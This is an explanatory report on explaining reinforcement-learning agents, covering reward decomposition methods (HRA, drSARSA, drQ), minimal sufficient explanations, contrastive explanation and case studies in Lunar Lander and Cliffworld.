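# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents: reward decomposition, causal explanation and interestingness of behaviour

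## What needs explaining about a learned agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to get as much reward as it can. The agent tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought reward. Such agents play board games and video games and control robots. But training usually produces a neural network, a large set of numbers that yields good actions without giving the reasons for them.

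Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give the grounds for an agent's behaviour in a form people can use, so that an engineer can find the fault in a misbehaving agent or a user can judge when to rely on one. This report focuses on three approaches. Reward decomposition divides the reward an agent expects into meaningful parts, causal explanation traces the causes and effects of an action, and interestingness analysis picks out the moments of behaviour that best show what the agent can and cannot do.

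### A lander and its two numbers

The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a standard practice task, is enough to show the problem. A small spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to come to rest on a pad. At every step the agent observes the *state*, which here is eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its two velocities, its angle, its rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. It then picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, fire the main engine, fire the left side engine, or fire the right side engine. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*. It loses 0.3 points for each frame of main-engine fire and 0.03 for each frame of side-engine fire, and gains 10 for each leg on the ground. It also gains points for getting nearer the pad and slowing down, and loses points for drifting away, speeding up or tilting. A crash subtracts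 100 points and a safe landing adds 100.

The agent's aim is to make the sum of future rewards large, with later reward counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a landing bonus of 100 points that is 100 steps ahead is worth about 37 points now. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value.

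Suppose the lander is low and falling fast, and its learned values are 62 for firing the main engine and 55 for coasting (both numbers are invented). The agent fires, and the values show that it prefers firing by 7 points, but not why. A safe landing scores 200 points more than a crash, so if firing cuts the risk of a crash by five percentage points, that adds about 10 points, ignoring discounting. Subtracting 3 points for extra fuel leaves the margin of 7. But the risk of a crash could also be the same for both actions, with the 10 points coming from a slower approach closer to the pad. The values would be 62 and 55 in both cases, so an engineer could not tell from them whether the agent has learned to avoid crashes.

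The parts disappear during training, long before anyone asks about them. Q-learning, a common training method, corrects its estimates after each step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Say the current estimate for firing is 60, the step's reward is −0.3 for fuel, the best value in the next state is 64, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The estimate moves to about 60.3. Fuel went into that figure, and so did every hope and danger of the next state, already added together.

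*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), however, argues that when there are few states and actions, a user can understand why an action is preferred just by looking at the table of Q-values. That seems reasonable for a small maze with one exit, where the values can only be about reaching the exit. It is not reasonable when several kinds of reward compete, as they do for the lander.

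Delay also makes an agent's actions harder to explain. A burn near the top of the screen uses fuel at once but may not help until a hundred frames later, so an onlooker may not see its purpose. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, give this as the reason that explaining such agents differs from explaining a classifier, which labels each input separately, whereas an agent's next state depends on what it did in the last one. People who share a space with an agent also may not know which goal it is pursuing. Even an agent's developers may not understand its choices. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations.

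### Why this rather than that?

A full answer to "why did it fire?" would include gravity, the random push at the start and the whole history of training, which is more than anyone wants. *Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, begins with the example of a fire. Oxygen and a spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton argues that many why-questions ask, explicitly or implicitly, why one thing happened (the *fact*) rather than another (the *foil*), and that a different foil calls for a different explanation. For example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other drought-stricken countries did not. A failure to build up food reserves might explain that.

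In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) state the resulting rule for learned agents, which is that an explanation of why P rather than Q should cite a cause that is present in the history of P and absent from that of Q. Gravity acts on the lander whether it fires or coasts, so it cannot explain why the lander fires rather than coasts. If the foil is coasting, the useful explanation is the speed of the fall. If the foil is firing a side engine, the explanation may be that the craft is already upright and has nothing to gain by turning.

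Lipton admits that the rule is harder to apply when one of the two cases never happened. It works smoothly with two actual cases, such as a patient who developed a disease and another who did not. When the lander fires, however, there is one lander in one state, and the coasting never took place. One option is to find another moment at which the agent did coast and ask how the two states differ. The other is to stay with the one state and estimate what each action would have led to, which takes a simulator or a learned model of the consequences. The first option answers "why now, when it coasted a second ago?" and the second answers "why fire at all, when it could have coasted?" A user may well want the second answer and receive the first. Lipton also leaves open what an explanation should include when several differences favour opposite actions, as they ordinarily do for the lander, because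 firing is safer but uses more fuel.

Contrast also has a practical appeal, since an explanation that lists only the differences should be shorter. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the philosophical case for contrast. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations and never did worse with them, at least when these were of reasonable size. So even people who ask contrastive questions may be better served by a complete explanation if it isn't too long.

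### One decision or the whole policy

A question about a learned agent can concern a single decision, such as why a lander fired its engine at a particular moment, or the whole policy, such as how it lands. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) uses the usual terms, *local* for an explanation of a specific decision and *global* for one of the model's general behaviour. A local explanation may not reveal the general behaviour. For example, a lander that brakes for an excellent reason at one moment may still have the habit of hovering over the pad until time runs out.

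Saliency maps are a common local explanation for agents that see images. They highlight the regions of an image that mattered to the agent's choice. One way to make a map is to blur a patch of the image and measure how much the policy's output changes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reports that saliency maps don't sufficiently explain these agents, because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective.

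Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and sorted the papers by what each method explains.

| What the method explains | A question it would answer about the lander | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
| A single action | Why did it fire at this step? | 105 |
| Learning | How did the policy come to be as it is? | 17 |
| A trajectory (one run of states and actions) | Which steps of this descent decided the outcome? | 11 |
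| An objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 |

Policies and single actions account for 297 of the 328 entries, partly because of how papers are classified. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) notes that the field has no agreed scheme and proposes three targets: policy, sequence and action. More than eighty papers that produce a readable policy, such as a decision tree, are classified under policy, although the tree also shows the reason for a single action. Rachum and colleagues concede that people can differ over which question a method mainly answers.

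Rachum and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions and of entire policies both miss patterns of behaviour. Imagine a music service that does well except that it answers one request in ten with *The Final Countdown*. The pattern needs explaining, rather than any single choice of that song, and an account of the entire policy would bury it among millions of other songs. They therefore define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number meaning more of the behaviour. For the lander, one could take a fixed set of low, fast states and average the probability that the agent fires in them. "Why does it brake so late?" then becomes a question about a measurable quantity. The paper proposes ways of answering such questions but does not test any of them.

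### Before 2019

Most early work explained plans that a computer had worked out from a known model of the task, without trial and error. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, trained power-plant operators by showing them a recommended action and one "relevant variable", roughly the reading whose change would most alter the expected value. Their method picked the same variable as a human expert in all ten test cases. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, broke the value of the best action into terms, each the expected frequency of some outcome times its reward. They then presented the fewest terms that proved the action better than every alternative, even if each omitted term took its worst possible value. Explanations for a system that prompts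 people with dementia through handwashing never needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Students who tried a course-advising version kept asking why one choice was better than another, so the researchers added side-by-side comparison. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes the policies of robot controllers, including learned ones, in words and answers people's queries about them. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, objected that this explains what the agent does but not why. They turned the alternative behaviour a user asked about into a second policy, simulated both policies, and reported the consequences that only one of them would have. Participants in their 82-person pilot preferred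 explanations of the policy to explanations of single actions and wanted ample information, but the task was a small grid in which the best next move was mostly obvious.

### Faithful, and understood

These studies measured different kinds of success. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what really produced the agent's action. Faithfulness is separate from whether people understand the explanation, and both are separate from whether people find it convincing. A printout of every weight in the lander's network would be faithful but useless, because nobody could understand it. Anyone can understand "It fired because it was about to crash", but that explanation is false if the agent fires below a certain height whatever its speed.

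The terms in Khan and colleagues' explanations provably establish that the recommended action is best according to the model. To find out whether people understood the explanations, the researchers asked 37 students, who said they could understand them without further information in 59% of cases. Twenty-four of them found human advisers' explanations easier. Students at first disagreed with the recommendation 26 times, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. That is welcome if the explanation is faithful and the model is good. Many of the students who still disagreed were thinking of their interests and career plans, which the model left out, so no faithful explanation of the model could have answered their objection.

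An explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful to how the agent decided is worse than one that is faithful but hard to understand. Milani and colleagues warn against systems that learn from human-written examples to produce a plausible reason for an agent's action, because the trust they gain isn't based on how the agent decided. Explanations that users can't understand are also common. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), significantly more users said they "did not understand anything at all" when given the most technical explanation, which relied on the rewards an agent expects. Puiutta and Veith found that researchers often neglected the human side of explanation and made little use of psychology or philosophy.

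Faithfulness is also harder to check than understanding. Researchers can test understanding by questioning people, but nobody can directly observe a model's decision-making process, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, points out. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and may not agree.

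### Three accounts of one burn

In the lander example, the agent's estimates were 62 for firing and 55 for coasting. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the task, already splits the reward into four components: crash or landing, the running reward for the approach, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. With reward decomposition, which learns a separate Q-value for each component, the engineer might see that firing is 10 points better on crash or landing, 3 points worse on main-engine fuel, and equal on the other two. This would show which of the two explanations for the seven-point gap is true of the agent's estimates. An action influence model, a causal diagram whose links are tied to the agent's actions, would give a chain in which firing slows the fall, the slower fall softens the touchdown, and the soft touchdown earns the landing reward. A behaviour summary, a short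 selection of clips, might omit this burn. It would show the engineer a handful of descents in which the choice between firing and coasting mattered a great deal, so that the engineer could judge whether the lander usually brakes in time.

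## Reward decomposition: splitting an agent's expectations into reasons

At every step, the simulator adds up the lander's separate rewards and gives the agent only the total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed giving the agent the separate rewards instead. The agent learns a Q-value for each reward and adds up the Q-values only when it has to choose an action.

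### A reward with several parts

Let C be the set of reward components. In place of a single reward R(s, a), the agent receives a vector, which is a list with one entry R_c(s, a) for each component c. The entries add up to the old reward:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

A frame in which the lander fires its main engine and moves closer to the pad might earn 0 for crash or landing, 1.2 for the approach, −0.3 for main-engine fuel and 0 for side-engine fuel, for a total of 0.9. The agent still has to maximise the total, so the task is unchanged. The components must sum to the original reward on every step. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the reward for crashing or landing replaces the other rewards on the last step, so the other components must be zero on that step.

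The Q-value splits in the same way. Write Q_c(s, a) for the Q-value that counts only component c, under the agent's policy π. Adding these up gives

Σ_c Q_c(s, a) = Σ_c E[r_c,₀ + γr_c,₁ + γ²r_c,₂ + …] = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = Q(s, a),

where E stands for the expected value and r_c,₁ is what component c pays one step from now. The second equality uses only the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, which holds even when the parts depend on one another. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the same for weighted sums, and point out that each component can itself be a complicated function of the state.

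With invented numbers for the four components, the lander's two values of 62 and 55 might come apart like this:

| Action | Crash or landing | Approach | Main-engine fuel | Side-engine fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire main engine | 60 | 12 | −9 | −1 | 62 |
| Coast | 50 | 12 | −6 | −1 | 55 |
| Difference | +10 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +7 |

The identity holds only if every component uses the same discount factor and assumes the same policy π for the steps that follow. The policy condition is easy to break, and the best-known method for learning component values breaks it.

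### Decomposition as an aid to learning

Researchers split rewards into parts long before they used those parts to explain an agent's behaviour. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. In some tasks, a subagent needs only a small part of the state, which makes its values much easier to learn.

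van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, pushed this to an extreme in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) gives every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward component. The value of one pellet depends mainly on how far away it is, whereas the value of the whole board depends on everything at once. The agent ended up with close to 1,800 value functions and scored 25,304 points from the standard start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

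Both groups knew that splitting the reward could make an agent behave less well. Russell and Zimdars found that subagents which each run Q-learning on their own reward produce behaviour that is suboptimal overall. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum HRA learns differs from the true optimal Q-value and that acting on it is generally not optimal. They accept this in exchange for faster learning, which is reasonable if the only goal is a high score. The trade-off is worse for explanation, because a person who sees "gold: 9.9" will take it as a forecast of how much gold the agent will get.

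### Three rules that differ in one action

All the methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare correct each component's estimate much as Q-learning corrects the total, with r_c as the component's reward for the step:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)].

They differ only in a′, the action that the update assumes will come next.

| Rule | The next action a′ | What the learned component values describe |
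|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component c alone | What each component could earn if it had sole control of the agent |
| drSARSA | The action the agent really takes next, including random exploration | What each component earns under the exploring policy |
| drQ | The action with the highest sum over all components | What each component earns under the overall best policy |

HRA effectively runs ordinary Q-learning separately on each component. drSARSA applies the Sarsa rule to each component, as Russell and Zimdars did with their subagents. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) from earlier work on teams of cooperating agents.

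A small example shows how much the choice of a′ matters. An agent is in a state with three options. It can take treasure worth 15 or gold worth 10, either of which ends the episode, or it can wait, which earns nothing and leaves it in the same state. The discount factor is 0.99, and the reward has two components, treasure and gold. The agent should take the treasure.

HRA calculates each component's value as if the agent will take that component's reward next. Waiting therefore has a value of 0.99 × 15 = 14.85 in the treasure component and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 in the gold component. The sum is 24.75, well above the 15 points for taking the treasure now, so the agent waits. A step later it is in the same state with the same values, so it keeps waiting for ever and earns nothing. The sum is misleading because it includes both rewards, although the agent can take only one.

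drQ calculates both components' values using the same next action. If that action is taking the treasure, waiting is worth 14.85 in treasure and nothing in gold. This is less than the 15 from taking the treasure immediately, so the agent takes it, which matches the action used in the calculation.

drSARSA also gets the decision right, but with slightly odd components. Say the agent picks a random action one time in ten. Occasionally it will stumble into the gold, so the gold component gives waiting a small value.

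| Rule | Waiting: treasure | Waiting: gold | Waiting: total | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 14.85 | 9.90 | 24.75 | Waits for ever |
| drSARSA, 10% exploration | 14.33 | 0.34 | 14.67 | Takes the treasure |
| drQ | 14.85 | 0 | 14.85 | Takes the treasure |

If the user switches exploration off after training, as people usually do, the agent will never collect the 0.34 points of gold. The designer can't fix this by training without exploration, because an explanation that compares two actions needs accurate values for the rejected action, and the agent learns those only by trying it.

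Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same trap in general and call such a state an attractor. With two rewards r₁ and r₂ that each end the episode, the agent waits for ever whenever γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). For rewards of 15 and 10 the threshold is 0.6, so almost any discount factor in normal use is high enough. The underlying mistake is that HRA adds up maxima where it should take the maximum of a sum:

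Σ_c max Q_c(s′, a′) ≥ max Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′),

with both maxima over the next action a′. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every component. Otherwise HRA overestimates the state, and it does so most where the components disagree.

An agent can fall into the trap even without an action for waiting. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent standing against a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away in a different direction. Moving towards one fruit means moving away from the other two. With one point per fruit, bumping into the wall is worth 3γ² under HRA's rule and moving is worth γ + 2γ³. For any γ between 0.5 and 1, bumping into the wall is worth more, so the agent does it indefinitely. In a simplified Pac-Man maze with γ = 0.9, an agent trained this way went straight to the middle and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this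 and gave near-optimal play, but it made the agent short-sighted, and the researchers found it much more sensitive to noise in the rewards than an agent trained by a rule like drQ's.

The agent that set the Ms. Pac-Man record used a different rule from the one now called HRA. It assumed that every next action is random, which van Seijen and colleagues had found worked better in a simple fruit-collecting task. The resulting components add up properly because they all assume the same policy, but that policy is to act at random. Laroche and colleagues give the example of an agent with such values that would avoid crossing a bridge, because someone stepping at random would probably fall off.

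### Why the components needed their own proof

drQ updates every component using the action that maximises their sum, so the updates add up to exactly the ordinary Q-learning update, as an early version of Laroche and colleagues' paper shows. The standard proofs that Q-learning finds the optimal values therefore apply to the sum.

The convergence proofs for Q-learning don't cover the separate parts of a decomposed Q-value. Those proofs rely on a property called contraction: applying the Q-learning update, averaged over random outcomes, to every entry of any two tables of Q-values shrinks the largest gap between the tables to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the update therefore brings every starting table closer to the same answer.

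A component's update lacks this property, because its next action depends on the other components too. Suppose that in the next state one action is worth 100 in treasure and nothing in gold, and another is worth nothing in treasure and 99.9 in gold. The treasure action has the higher total, so the treasure component's target includes 0.99 × 100 = 99. If the gold value rises by 0.2, the gold action has the higher total and the treasure target drops by 99, so the update has enlarged the change instead of shrinking it.

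Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the components converge anyway. They assume the usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α shrink, but not too quickly (their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite). Then, with probability 1, every Q_c(s, a) converges to the value of component c under the optimal policy. There is no contraction early in learning, but they show that one exists after a finite number of updates. Roughly, the total is by then accurate enough that the best action in each state has stopped changing, so learning each component only requires evaluating a fixed policy.

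The theorem refers to *the* optimal policy, but exact ties can produce several optimal policies with the same total value and different explanations. If the gold in the example were also worth 15, taking either prize would be optimal. Waiting would be worth 14.85 in both cases, but all of that value would come from treasure under one policy and from gold under the other.

The theorem's guarantee also applies only to agents that store a separate value for every state and action. For tasks too big for that, the researchers used the same rule without the guarantee, replacing the table of values with neural networks in a variant of DQN, the method DeepMind used to learn Atari games from the screen. The agent uses a slightly out-of-date copy of the networks to pick the best next action overall. It trains each component's network towards that component's reward plus the copy's value for that action.

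### Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the accuracy of the learned components in Cliffworld, a grid task small enough to solve exactly. The grid contains cliffs worth −10 points, gold bars worth 10, a monster, and two treasures worth 1 and 15. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. At intervals during training, they computed the true component values for each agent's current policy and averaged the differences between those and the values the agent had learned.

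The drQ and drSARSA agents learned the optimal route to the larger treasure, and their errors fell to nearly zero. The HRA agent failed, and its errors stayed large. In the cell directly below the treasure, where it only had to move up, it tried to move right, into a wall, and stayed there until the episode timed out. It did this because it expected about the same amount of treasure from every move, but extra gold from each of the three moves that did not end the episode. As in the example with waiting, the gold values were calculated as if the agent would go on to fetch the gold, and the treasure values as if it would take the treasure.

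The researchers conclude that explanations of an HRA agent can mislead. The gold bar would mislead a user who took it as a forecast of what would happen next, because the agent never gets the gold. But the bar accurately reflects how the agent chooses. The agent adds up these numbers, and the imaginary gold is why it stays by the wall. The bar would therefore help an engineer looking for the bug, as it helped the researchers.

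The evidence against drSARSA is weaker than the evidence against HRA, and the case for preferring drQ to drSARSA is mostly theoretical. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that values which include exploration can produce counterintuitive explanations, and say their experiments show this. In Cliffworld, however, drSARSA's errors were also close to zero, and they describe its component values in the problem cell as qualitatively identical to drQ's. This is a little surprising, because the best route runs along the cliffs, where an exploring agent will sometimes step off.

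### From differences to reasons

Once the component values are reliable, a contrastive question such as "why fire rather than coast?" has a direct answer. The *reward difference explanation* (RDX) for preferring action a₁ to action a₂ is the list of differences

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. The differences add up to the margin between the two actions. The bottom row of the lander's table is an RDX. Researchers usually draw an RDX as a bar chart with one bar per component.

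Subtracting removes whatever the two actions have in common. The lander expects 12 points from the approach whichever action it takes, so the approach looks important in the list of values but doesn't affect the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues make a similar point about agents with continuous actions, such as a throttle setting, where there is no obvious single foil. They measure a component's *influence* by removing it from the total and seeing how much this changes the direction in which the agent would adjust its action. A component with a large value has little influence if that value is nearly the same for every action.

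An RDX can get long. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, for instance, had a reward with more than ten parts. The *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX) is a shorter list that still proves the point. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, had sketched an earlier version for a game in which an agent collects fruit and avoids lightning, but it listed only advantages. The version by Juozapaitis and colleagues has two sets:

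1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the disadvantage, d.
2. The critical advantages, MSX⁺, are the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d.
3. Add up the critical advantages, leaving out the smallest of them. Call the result v. It is the most that the agent could claim without that last advantage.
4. The critical disadvantages, MSX⁻, are the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v.

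Suppose firing differs from coasting by +4 on speed, +3 on crashing, +1 on tilt, −5 on main-engine fuel and −1 on distance from the pad. Firing is better by 2 overall. The total disadvantage d is 5 + 1 = 6. The speed advantage alone does not outweigh this, but speed and crashing together total 7, so the critical advantages are +4 and +3. Leaving out the smaller of these, +3, gives v = 4. The fuel disadvantage of 5 is greater than 4 on its own, so the only critical disadvantage is −5.

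The explanation, then, is that firing is better for speed and for avoiding a crash, and that both reasons are necessary because firing costs so much fuel. Tilt and distance drop out. The two critical advantages outweigh every disadvantage, including the one that the explanation omits, and that is what makes it sufficient. (The three remaining numbers also happen to add up to 2, the true margin, but that is a coincidence.)

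Finding the sets is easy, because taking the largest differences first always gives the smallest set. How much the MSX shortens the list of advantages depends on how close the decision is. The advantages it leaves out must add up to less than the margin between the two actions, so when the margin is tiny, the MSX includes nearly all of them. Khan and colleagues saw the same tendency in their earlier explanations of recommended plans. In their course-advising task, 134 explanations needed one term and 48 needed two. The rival action was worth on average 46% as much as the recommended one in the one-term cases and 81% as much in the two-term cases.

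Khan and colleagues used a stricter test, which compared the chosen action with every alternative and assumed the worst case. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare only two actions and use the negative values that the agent predicts. Their explanations are shorter and closer to how the agent decides, because the agent does not assume the worst case either. However, an MSX can be no more accurate than the predictions it uses.

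The published definition has a small flaw. If all the differences are positive, say +4, +3 and +1, the disadvantage is 0, and the smallest set whose sum is *greater* than 0 contains one reason, the +4. According to the paper's text, however, both sets are empty in this case, which shows that the agent expects a₁ to be better in every respect. The formula for the critical disadvantages has no solution here, because there are no disadvantages to add up. It also has no solution when an exact balance occurs, as with +4, +1 and −4. Anyone who programs the MSX has to treat these cases separately. When an action is better in every respect, saying so is surely more useful than naming its largest advantage.

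### What the researchers found in Lunar Lander

For *Lunar Lander*, Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into eight components: a crash penalty, a landing bonus, two penalties for using fuel, and separate scores for tilt, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. The last four are *shaping rewards*, which the designer adds to guide learning because crashes and landings alone give the agent very little feedback at first. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently, but the HRA agent got steadily worse.

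The researchers were surprised to find that shaping rewards almost entirely determined what the two successful agents did. In one typical state near the pad, they expected avoiding a crash to matter most, but the MSX for firing the main engine listed speed and distance from the pad. Crashing and landing hardly counted, there or at other decision points. This could be a problem because, as van Seijen and colleagues note, extra rewards of a form called potential-based leave the optimal policy unchanged, but other extra rewards may not. An agent guided by those other rewards may be pursuing the wrong goal.

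On a less worrying reading, the crash difference could be close to zero even in an agent that learned to brake because crashes are heavily penalised. A Q-value assumes that the agent departs from its policy for only one action. A lander that has learned to brake will brake on the next frame if it doesn't on this one, so coasting for a single frame barely changes its risk of crashing, although it affects the speed score at once. MacGlashan and colleagues, who used a different learning method and a version of the task with continuous actions, found a pattern that fits either reading. They found that position, tilt and speed, averaged over ten training runs, kept a large influence throughout, which they take as a sign of possible over-reliance on shaping. The influence of the crash penalty was high at first and then declined, as it would if the agent had learned early to avoid crashes and the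 penalty no longer affected its choice at each step. Retraining with weaker shaping rewards would help to tell the two readings apart.

The HRA agent learned to crash rather than land, either by toppling over or by flying out of the frame. Just before one crash, the RDX for doing nothing rather than firing showed that doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel use and speed, as well as the risk of unbalancing the craft. Each component had learned its values as though it alone controlled the lander, and for several components those values were higher if the flight ended soon.

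The component values also revealed a training error that other components would have hidden in the total. The HRA agent had learned huge positive values for penalties, which can only subtract points. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the widely used optimiser that adjusts the network's weights. Adam changes its step size during training, which could push a few penalty values slightly above zero early on. Later updates used those values as targets and amplified the error. HRA's rule probably made this worse, since taking the maximum favours overestimates.

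Their example is the speed penalty, which is slightly awkward because slowing down raises the reward in the Farama Foundation's version. The crash penalty is a clearer example, and MacGlashan and colleagues found the same kind of error there. After their agent had learned to land, its predictions for crashing kept drifting above and below zero. They fixed this by forcing the predictions to stay negative, which didn't improve the agent's flying but made its values easier to interpret.

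All of these are case studies in which researchers examined agents they had trained themselves. They show that an expert can find real faults by looking at components, but they don't establish whether other people can, or whether an expert finds more faults with the components than without them. Juozapaitis and colleagues intended their interface for experts. A separate experiment with 124 people, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on a wider group.

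### Decomposition as a tool for engineers

MacGlashan and colleagues developed decomposition further as a debugging method. Comparing each component's prediction with what the agent later received can show where the agent lacks information. Their lander predicted most components well, but its prediction for the landing bonus stopped changing after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations stay the same during that time, so the agent could not tell how long ago it had landed. Adding a timer to the observations improved the prediction.

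In another task, a two-legged robot had to walk across rough ground. Early in training it mostly stood still. The components showed that the penalty for falling dominated its decisions, and that it expected almost no reward for moving forward because it had rarely done so. The researchers cut the weight of the falling penalty to a hundredth and raised it back to full strength during training, and the robot made significantly more progress early on. An engineer might well have guessed the cause without the components, but would have had to retrain the robot to check each guess.

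Splitting the values made learning harder. The group's training method keeps two networks and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against over-optimism. At first they took the lower estimate for each component separately, and the agent did significantly worse across eight tasks than one with undivided values. Choosing separately for each component, whether the lowest value as here or the highest as in HRA, produces a set of numbers that doesn't match any single estimate of the agent's future. They then took all the components from whichever network had the lower total. With this change and a method for reconciling conflicting updates, the divided agent matched the undivided one overall.

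Since then, researchers have mostly combined decomposition with other explanation methods, as in six of the works Saulières lists, or looked for easier ways to obtain the components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model read the code of a reward function, identify its meaningful parts and rewrite it to return them separately. It can also split a Q-value by when the reward is expected. An engineer can check that the rewritten parts add up to the original by running both versions on the same steps, but it is harder to check whether a person would find those parts meaningful.

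*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to footballers, treating them as the agents. It describes the reward for each action as a weighted sum of tactical features and learns from match data how much of each feature tends to follow. The value of a pass then splits into contributions that a coach can inspect. As with the lander, those contributions assume a policy for all later actions, which here is the players' observed behaviour. A pass can therefore get a low value even if it would have been excellent for a team that knew how to exploit it.

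## What a list of reward components leaves out

An explanation based on reward components can only use the terms somebody chose when splitting the reward. A football coach cannot learn that a pass was good because it tired the opponents if nobody made tiredness one of those terms. The components also don't show when the agent expects each reward, which features of the situation led it to expect that reward, or which experiences gave it the preference. Researchers have tried to fill each of these gaps.

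### The choice of components

A courier robot has time for one of two rounds. The north round delivers a parcel to Ann and an urgent letter to Ben, and the south round delivers an ordinary letter to Ann and a parcel to Ben. Each parcel is worth 6 points, the urgent letter 2 and the ordinary letter 1. Ignoring discounting, the north round is worth 8 points and the south round 7, so the robot goes north. Its designer could split the reward by customer or by type of item:

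| Split | Component | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By customer | Ann | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| By customer | Ben | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| By item | Parcels | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| By item | Letters | 2 | 1 | +1 |

Both splits add up to the same reward for every delivery, so a robot trained with drQ would behave the same way under either. But under the first split, the explanation for going north is that it is better for Ann and somewhat worse for Ben. Under the second, the explanation is that the northern letter is more valuable, and there is no disadvantage. Ben might complain of favouritism after seeing the first explanation but not the second. Both explanations are faithful, because a robot trained on either set of components does add up those numbers, so the choice between them has to depend on what the person wants to know.

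A designer could add 100 points to one component and subtract 100 from another whenever the robot goes north. The total reward would stay the same, but the explanation would show a huge, meaningless advantage for going north in the first component. Requiring the components to add up to the reward therefore does very little to keep the explanation sensible.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, tried to learn a good split automatically. They note that every task has endless valid splits, including useless ones such as giving each component an equal share of every reward. They look for components that an agent can collect separately, like different resources. Let π_j be the policy that collects the most of component j, and let U_i(π_j) be the amount of component i that this policy collects. The method searches for the split that maximises

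J = E[Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j)].

The first sum is large if every component is worth pursuing, and the second is small if pursuing one component earns little reward from the others. Each component receives a share of the reward between 0 and 1, which rules out the trick with the 100 points.

In a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner, the method split the grid into halves when given two components. With three, it kept the top half together and separated the two bottom corners, and with four it gave each corner its own component. These divisions are sensible, but the designer still chooses the number of components, and the reasons given for the agent's behaviour change with that number. Training could also go wrong, as in one run that put all four corners into a single component. The researchers reduced this problem by giving extra weight to whichever component was closest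 to becoming worthless, and they kept the best of four runs.

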